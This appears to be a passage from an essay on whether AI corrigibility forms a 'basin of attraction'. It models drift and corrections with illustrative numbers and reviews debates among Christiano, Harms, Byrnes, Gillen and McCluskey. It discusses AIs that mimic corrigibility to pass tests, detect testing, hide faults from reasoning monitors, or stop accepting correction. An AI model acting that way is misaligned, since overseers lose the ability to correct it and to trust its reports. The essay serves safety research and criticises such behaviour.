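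These checks work well for groceries because the woman can recognise the right butter when she sees it. They would help much less if she asked the assistant to invest her pension for the next thirty years. She could confirm that it bought the funds it had named, but she might not learn for decades whether those purchases fitted what she meant by a safe retirement.

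## Whether corrections keep drift small over time

Drift stays small only if corrections keep up with it. A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates what this requires.

Let *x* be the shopping assistant's drift, or how far its way of reading lists has moved from what the woman wants. Each month adds an amount *d* of new drift, and corrections remove a share *k* of the drift that was there when the month began:

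next *x* = *x* + *d* − *kx*.

Drift stops growing when corrections remove as much as the month adds, which happens at *x* = *d*/*k*.

For an assistant that checks, *k* is the chance that every step of a correction succeeds. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of noticing a piece of drift, a 70 percent chance of then asking about it, and a 90 percent chance of getting the right answer and understanding it, and it always acts on the answer. Then *k* = 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 1, or about 0.5. If *d* is 0.3, drift rises from 0 to 0.3 in the first month, then to 0.45 and 0.525, and settles at 0.6. A literal assistant depends on the woman's complaints. If these correct only 5 percent of its drift each month, its drift settles at 6, ten times as much.

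The assistant that checks still has some drift, because corrections always lag behind. Keeping that drift small also requires every step to work. If the assistant noticed only 10 percent of its drift, *k* would fall to about 0.06 and drift would settle at 4.8, nearly as high as for the literal assistant, however well it handled the other steps. The hedge fund experiments, in which models often continued drift they had inherited, suggest that such a failure is plausible.

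### When drift weakens its own detection

With a fixed *k*, drift always settles, no matter how large it was at the start. But the thrifty assistant failed to notice its thrift because it was thrifty. To include this, let the share corrected shrink as drift grows:

*k* = 0.5 × e^(−*x*/4).

The table shows what happens in a month when *d* is still 0.3.

| Drift at the start | Share corrected | Amount corrected | Change over the month |
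|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 0.22 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.61 | −0.31 |
| 4 | 18% | 0.74 | −0.44 |
| 8 | 7% | 0.54 | −0.24 |
| 12 | 2.5% | 0.30 | about 0 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 0.15 | +0.15 |

An assistant whose drift starts below about 12 ends up with drift near 0.7. Above 12, each month adds more drift than corrections remove, so drift keeps growing. The range below 12 is a basin of attraction. If drift is pictured as a marble in a bowl, 0.7 is the bottom and 12 is the rim. Calling the basin broad means that the rim is far from the bottom.

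The basin depends on the pace of change. Corrections remove at most 0.74 a month, when *x* is 4. If *d* exceeds 0.74, drift never settles, wherever it starts. Even doubling *d* to 0.6 raises the resting level from 0.7 to about 2 and lowers the rim from 12 to about 7.

Whether corrections keep drift small depends on how much the assistant drifts between reviews. If it starts learning three times as fast, it adds 0.9 of drift a month, which is too much for monthly reviews to correct. Three equally good reviews a month would reduce the drift between reviews to 0.3. Without more reviews, total drift climbs from 0.7 to the rim in about 40 months. Slowing the assistant's learning again will rescue it only if this happens before drift reaches the rim. The danger would be easy to miss because total drift grows by less than 0.2 a month for more than a year in the middle of the climb.

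A single large change could also carry the assistant over the rim. For example, its developers might replace the underlying model and add more than 11 units of drift at once.

### Christiano's and Harms's arguments for a basin

In *Corrigibility*, Christiano considers AI systems that design their own successors. An AI generally wants its successors to share its preferences. If it has a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, it will pass on the distortion, and copying mistakes may add to it. A corrigible AI instead wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences. It may understand these only roughly, but it knows that the overseer wants it to understand them better. So it tries to improve its successor, and a range of imperfect starting points lead towards the same result. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, whereas others picture walking on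 a balance beam.

In the model's terms, he claims that *k* stays high over a wide range of *x*, because an AI with somewhat wrong preferences still wants to correct them. He doesn't expect this from an AI that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values. A slight difference in values would turn that AI into the overseer's adversary, so its basin would have almost no width.

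Christiano also applies the argument to the gradual drift in values that may occur as developers build more powerful systems out of weaker ones. He expects the system to keep managing this drift unless it grows large enough to break corrigibility. Developers could then focus on preventing distinct failures and worry less about each slight change. He admits that this is a simplification, because some small changes to a mind would certainly break its corrigibility, and developers have to build systems in which such changes are unlikely.

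Yudkowsky warned that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then reconsider the principle once it became more intelligent and act on it in some extreme way. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a separate rule it could reconsider.

Max Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, relies more on the AI's creators. Harms thinks corrigibility is almost the only useful goal that an AI would have no reason to protect from change, so an almost corrigible AI should help its creators make it more corrigible. Developers would slowly refine the AI using examples designed to make it fail. Unlike Christiano, Harms doesn't expect corrigibility to appear by itself in systems trained to satisfy people's immediate preferences.

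Harms also describes an opposing force. Corrigibility may be "anti-natural", in which case almost corrigible AI systems would learn to be less corrigible over time. This would add to *d* in the model. In 2024, Harms said it was unclear which force would be stronger.

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) present the basin as a hypothesis and propose a test. Researchers would train models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters to be corrigible, then check whether the models stayed corrigible as further training made them more capable and over long periods of operation.

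Their examples of corrigible behaviour include an AI that decides to learn English so that its principal can correct it in words. Once it has learned the basics, it tells the principal what it is doing and offers to try to forget the language if this was a mistake. In another example, an AI notices that it uses more resources each day than it needs, works out how much it could cut back without becoming slow, and asks whether the balance is right. Both AIs raise something about themselves that nobody had asked about. A model trained on such examples might ask more goal questions, but each example starts after the AI has noticed something to raise.

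### Staying corrigible and becoming corrigible

In a discussion of Byrnes's doubts about the basin, one participant pointed out that people were using the same phrase for two claims. One is that a corrigible AI will stay corrigible because it will notice and repair any damage to its corrigibility. The other is that a partly corrigible AI will become fully corrigible because even a rough version of "do what people want" includes helping them make it fully corrigible.

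In the model, an AI with a resting level near zero and a rim at 1 would stay corrigible if its developers built it almost perfectly, but it would not help developers who started at 3, outside the rim. The participant thought it more plausible that a corrigible AI would stay corrigible than that a roughly corrigible one would become fully so. An AI given a rough definition of corrigibility might settle into a nearby trap and never repair the definition.

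Byrnes disputes both claims, arguing that an AI can change in an enormous number of ways and that the basin exists only if something corrects every one of them. If there were a million directions in which the AI could drift, and each had an independent 99.999 percent chance of being corrected, the chance that all of them would be corrected is about 0.005 percent.

Byrnes accepts that the calculation would be wrong if one reason covered every direction. For example, a single proof shows that 1 + 1 doesn't equal any number above 2, so nobody has to check each number separately. Training could provide such a reason if developers could measure corrigibility and reward it, because any loss of corrigibility would lower the score, whatever the cause. But a deceptive AI can earn the same score by behaving like a corrigible one, and Byrnes knows of no measure that would tell them apart. He thinks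 that without such a measure, the argument depends on the AI monitoring itself, and its monitoring can drift along with everything else, as it did in his story about the operator's friend.

Rohin Shah objected that the same reasoning would show that an AI can't stay risky or become powerful, since either requires many things to hold at once. He also thinks the many things needed for an AI to stay corrigible would hold for a common reason, which is that the AI is intelligent and doesn't want to lose its corrigibility. Most ways of handling a glass would break it, but this doesn't mean that all the glasses in Shah's house are broken. Byrnes answered that power is different because developers can reward it directly, for instance by training an AI to earn as much money as possible.

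Another researcher compared the AI to a person offered a pill that would make them slightly more willing to commit murder. The person would refuse, knowing that one pill would make them more willing to take the next. Byrnes replied that real changes don't come labelled with their effects. He might read a news article about someone in a coma, start thinking about consciousness, and somehow end up believing that murder is a little less bad than he had thought, and by then he wouldn't want to change back.

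A third participant described a space probe that engineers can reprogram by radio. If they have given it an awkward programming language, they can use that language to upload a better one. But if they upload instructions that don't work at all, the probe won't respond to any later signal. An AI that obeys only polite orders is like the probe with the awkward language, because people could politely tell it to obey all orders. Byrnes agreed that most faults can be corrected this way, but he argued that a few can't, and that an AI that runs for long enough will probably develop one of them.

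I think this exchange comes down to whether *k* can be zero in some directions.

Shah's common reason would keep it above zero in all of them. If Byrnes is right, a few kinds of drift add up year after year, even if corrections handle the rest well.

Shah also expects an AI to get better at keeping its goals stable as it becomes more intelligent. In Shah's analogy, a toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble its brain is in trouble, but an adult who knows what the buttons do can avoid them. Byrnes replied that an AI might become dangerous before it learns to keep its goals stable, and that increasing its capabilities would make both happen sooner.

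### Where the basin leads

The model measures drift from what the principal wants, which may be a poor guide. Wei Dai points out in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) that overseers can have preferences they would give up if they thought more carefully. Many powerful people, for instance, choose advisers who tell them they are right. An AI corrected by such people would settle close to their distorted preferences. A good result would also require a basin of attraction that drew people's own values towards something better. But if that basin exists, an AI aimed directly at human values might benefit from it too, which would weaken Christiano's case for aiming at corrigibility.

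One reply suggested that the basin is thin in some directions and thick in others. A process for working out values could correct itself if it removed mistakes faster than it introduced new ones, which is the same condition as in the drift model. Another commenter doubted that there would be only one resting point. The AI helps shape the society in which later overseers grow up, and those overseers then correct the AI. Each step could seem reasonable to people at the time, but the series could still end somewhere that people today would find appalling. The AI might stay close to its overseers throughout, so *x* would remain small.

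### The cargo ship

Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, criticises the plan to start with a roughly corrigible AI and improve it by trial and error, with the AI's help. He argues that this process will stop revealing faults to fix long before the AI is safely corrigible. He has more hope for theoretical work on what would make an AI corrigible and keep it so.

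He imagines a shipbuilder who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, but has to promise the customer that it will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. The early versions leak or handle badly when loaded. The builder can see and fix these faults, and the ship soon passes every test that can be done on the lake.

Most of the builder's work is still to come after the lake tests. A storm at sea will strain the hull more than any test on the lake, and by then salt, sea life and small collisions will have weakened it. The builder has to estimate the greatest force the waves could exert, work out how strong each part must be, and test the parts one by one. Fixing only the faults found on the lake would leave the ship too weak, and making blind changes until each fault disappeared would have no chance of making it strong enough.

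Developers test an AI while it has little control over its situation, has learned little from experience and hasn't thought about how to improve itself. Later, the same AI might work in a laboratory where it has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself with the engineers' approval, and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen expects these changes to bring out goals that no earlier test revealed.

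He illustrates this with people. Someone may not know they have a desire until it becomes achievable. They may drop a habit that pleased their parents once they examine the reasons for it. And someone who behaves well by imagining a mentor's approval may learn the mentor's blind spots, and then avoid only the misbehavior the mentor would notice.

He thinks machine learning makes this worse, because the easiest way to stop bad behaviour is to train against examples of it. The behaviour stops, but the engineers don't know whether they have removed its cause or taught the AI to pass their tests. If the cause remains, they have lost the evidence of it.

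The AI's cooperation can't make up for the researchers' lack of experience with the coming changes, because the AI hasn't been through them either. Like the researchers, it can mostly only speculate about them. It may find some faults by examining itself, but even if it is honest, it can report only the ones it has noticed.

In terms of the model, Gillen argues that corrections miss some of the drift. Suppose tests and questions can reveal 90 percent of new drift and the other 10 percent stays hidden. With *k* fixed at 0.5, the visible part settles at 0.54. The hidden part grows by 0.03 a month and reaches 3.6 after ten years. Anyone measuring drift would see a steady 0.54 and conclude that the corrections were working.

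One of the ways Gillen considers to keep the process going is to improve every part of it. He agrees that each fault developers catch helps a little, but thinks the benefit soon levels off, so developers should estimate the remaining risk. His own method is to list design faults that would pass every test and cause trouble later. After doing this for several theories of how an AI might work, he concludes that the approach is "near guaranteed to fail". He acknowledges that the exercise could exaggerate the risk by rewarding people for inventing far-fetched faults.

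Developers could also keep testing and retraining the AI slowly while it does research. Gillen replies that an AI as good as the best researchers may know when it is being tested. Developers could read its written reasoning too, but a fault may not show up there until the conditions that trigger it occur, and a capable model may be able to foresee what will happen if it writes a thought down. He expects engineers to find reasoning that looks worrying but ambiguous, retrain the AI until such reasoning disappears, and then give it more freedom.

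In the comments, Gillen applies this to *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario. In its more hopeful ending, developers train a model called Safer-1 in various environments and read its reasoning to see which environment produces the right goals. They use the results to train Safer-2, which then oversees models too advanced for people to follow. Gillen objects that this procedure selects for reasoning that looks corrigible, and that the developers then rely on Safer-2 in matters that people can't check.

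### Replies to the critique

Harms had already accepted much of this. In November 2025, after conversations with Gillen, he added a warning to *0. CAST* that lists the basin metaphor among its serious flaws. He still thinks corrigibility is the best target, but he now stresses that a small change to a mind can make a large difference to its corrigibility. An AI might be very close to corrigible in its behaviour and still need a completely different architecture to become fully corrigible, and a change that large could move it out of the basin. The model omits this difficulty because it treats drift as a distance that corrections can shorten bit by bit.

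Herd seems to have moved in the same direction. The first comment under Gillen's post is evidently his, since the writer refers to Herd's posts as their own. The commenter writes that "there really isn't much of a basin", but still expects real help from an AI of roughly human ability that believes it is aligned. In the commenter's view, such an AI can help people guess how it or its successors might go wrong, until it discovers that it is misaligned or meets conditions very unlike its training. It will then be as much against people as it was for them shortly before. This would mean that *k* stays high until the AI makes its discovery and then drops to zero, rather than fading gradually as drift grows.

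That claim is much weaker than the "broad basin" claim in Herd's 2024 post. The comment adds that the current path is more likely than not to kill everyone, but that fairly small changes to alignment methods might prevent this, because so much remains uncertain. In a later comment, the same writer suggests that more hopeful people may disagree with Gillen because they think the lake is quite like the ocean, so a ship built twice as strong as the lake requires would survive the ocean.

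Another commenter asked about a period when an AI has begun to meet new conditions but still wants people's help, and so could warn them. An AI needs such a period to correct its drift by asking. Gillen agreed that one could exist, but thought many changes would happen too quickly. When people realize they don't endorse a habit, they usually realize it all at once.

Others replied that people often keep a habit for years after they stop endorsing it, and that people who lose their religious faith tend to lose it in stages. A believer might take early doubts to a pastor, who could persuade them to keep their faith. Gillen thought this was a decent comparison, with humans as the pastor, and agreed that this kind of correction can sometimes work. But he said that during the slow build-up, people often don't know they are about to change their minds. If the same is true of an AI, it will have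 nothing to report until the change is over.

One practical answer to the ship example was that engineers could put copies of the bolted joints in warm seawater, let them corrode by ten years' worth in about a month, and then test how well they would hold up in a storm. This would reproduce some of the ocean's effects without leaving the lake. The test works because engineers already know that rust weakens bolts and that warm water speeds up rusting. Gillen complains that AI researchers lack this kind of knowledge, so they don't know which tests would stand in for ten research projects. One commenter estimated that the field is about a tenth of the way there and said this is how safety engineering normally goes, though he doubted the work would be finished in another five years.

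The same commenter argued that a capable AI would take over more and more of the correcting, because a good reasoner never stops learning from evidence. Gillen answered that after enough learning the AI would stop accepting correction, a problem called fully updated deference. The two ended up disagreeing about what "corrigibility" means.

Peter McCluskey (2026), in *Corrigibility scales to value alignment*, replies that Gillen has given a reason to think alignment is hard, but not a reason to prefer another goal to corrigibility. He expects a period when an AI is corrigible in situations like those in its training but might not be in unusual ones. A sensible principal would then keep the AI away from unusual situations while working to make it fully corrigible. A commenter objected that some errors will stay hidden until the AI becomes powerful. If people can no longer correct it by then,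 corrigibility will have lost much of its value.

### How fast capabilities grow

Herd's original argument required slow growth, and the model supports that condition for visible drift. If an AI that checks starts to learn ten times as fast while its principal still reviews it once a month, its drift settles at 6 even with *k* fixed at 0.5, the same level as the literal assistant's. If drift also makes itself harder to detect, it never settles.

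The principal can respond by reviewing the AI more often, but only up to a point. Harms, whom McCluskey quotes, sees perhaps a 25 percent chance that a corrigible AI would have to work at speeds and levels of complexity beyond what a team of wise operators could verify. He thinks the chance is higher if many groups have the technology. McCluskey is less worried about complexity, because people who trust a mechanic to be honest can take his advice about wheel alignment without understanding his reasoning, and there may be more ways to test an AI's honesty than a person's. He considers speed a harder problem, because some decisions may be too urgent for the AI to consult anyone. He mainly hopes that corrigible AI systems caught in a race would prioritize a worldwide agreement to slow down.

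McCluskey also expects the AI to help the principal become more capable, which would keep *k* from falling as the AI advances. He sees some risk that the principal would get into the habit of approving whatever the AI proposes, and says he doesn't know how to analyse that risk.

Gillen doesn't think a slower pace would make much difference by itself. More frequent reviews can't correct drift that no review detects, so in his view slow growth with poor feedback is just as bad as fast growth. Time would help if people used it to make hidden drift visible. He foresees only one good outcome from working with AI systems to improve AI systems, in which the engineers or the AI systems realise how poor they are at finding and fixing faults and push for a pause. Researchers would then develop designs whose beliefs and desires people can read, and learn to verify that these are the ones the AI acts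 on.
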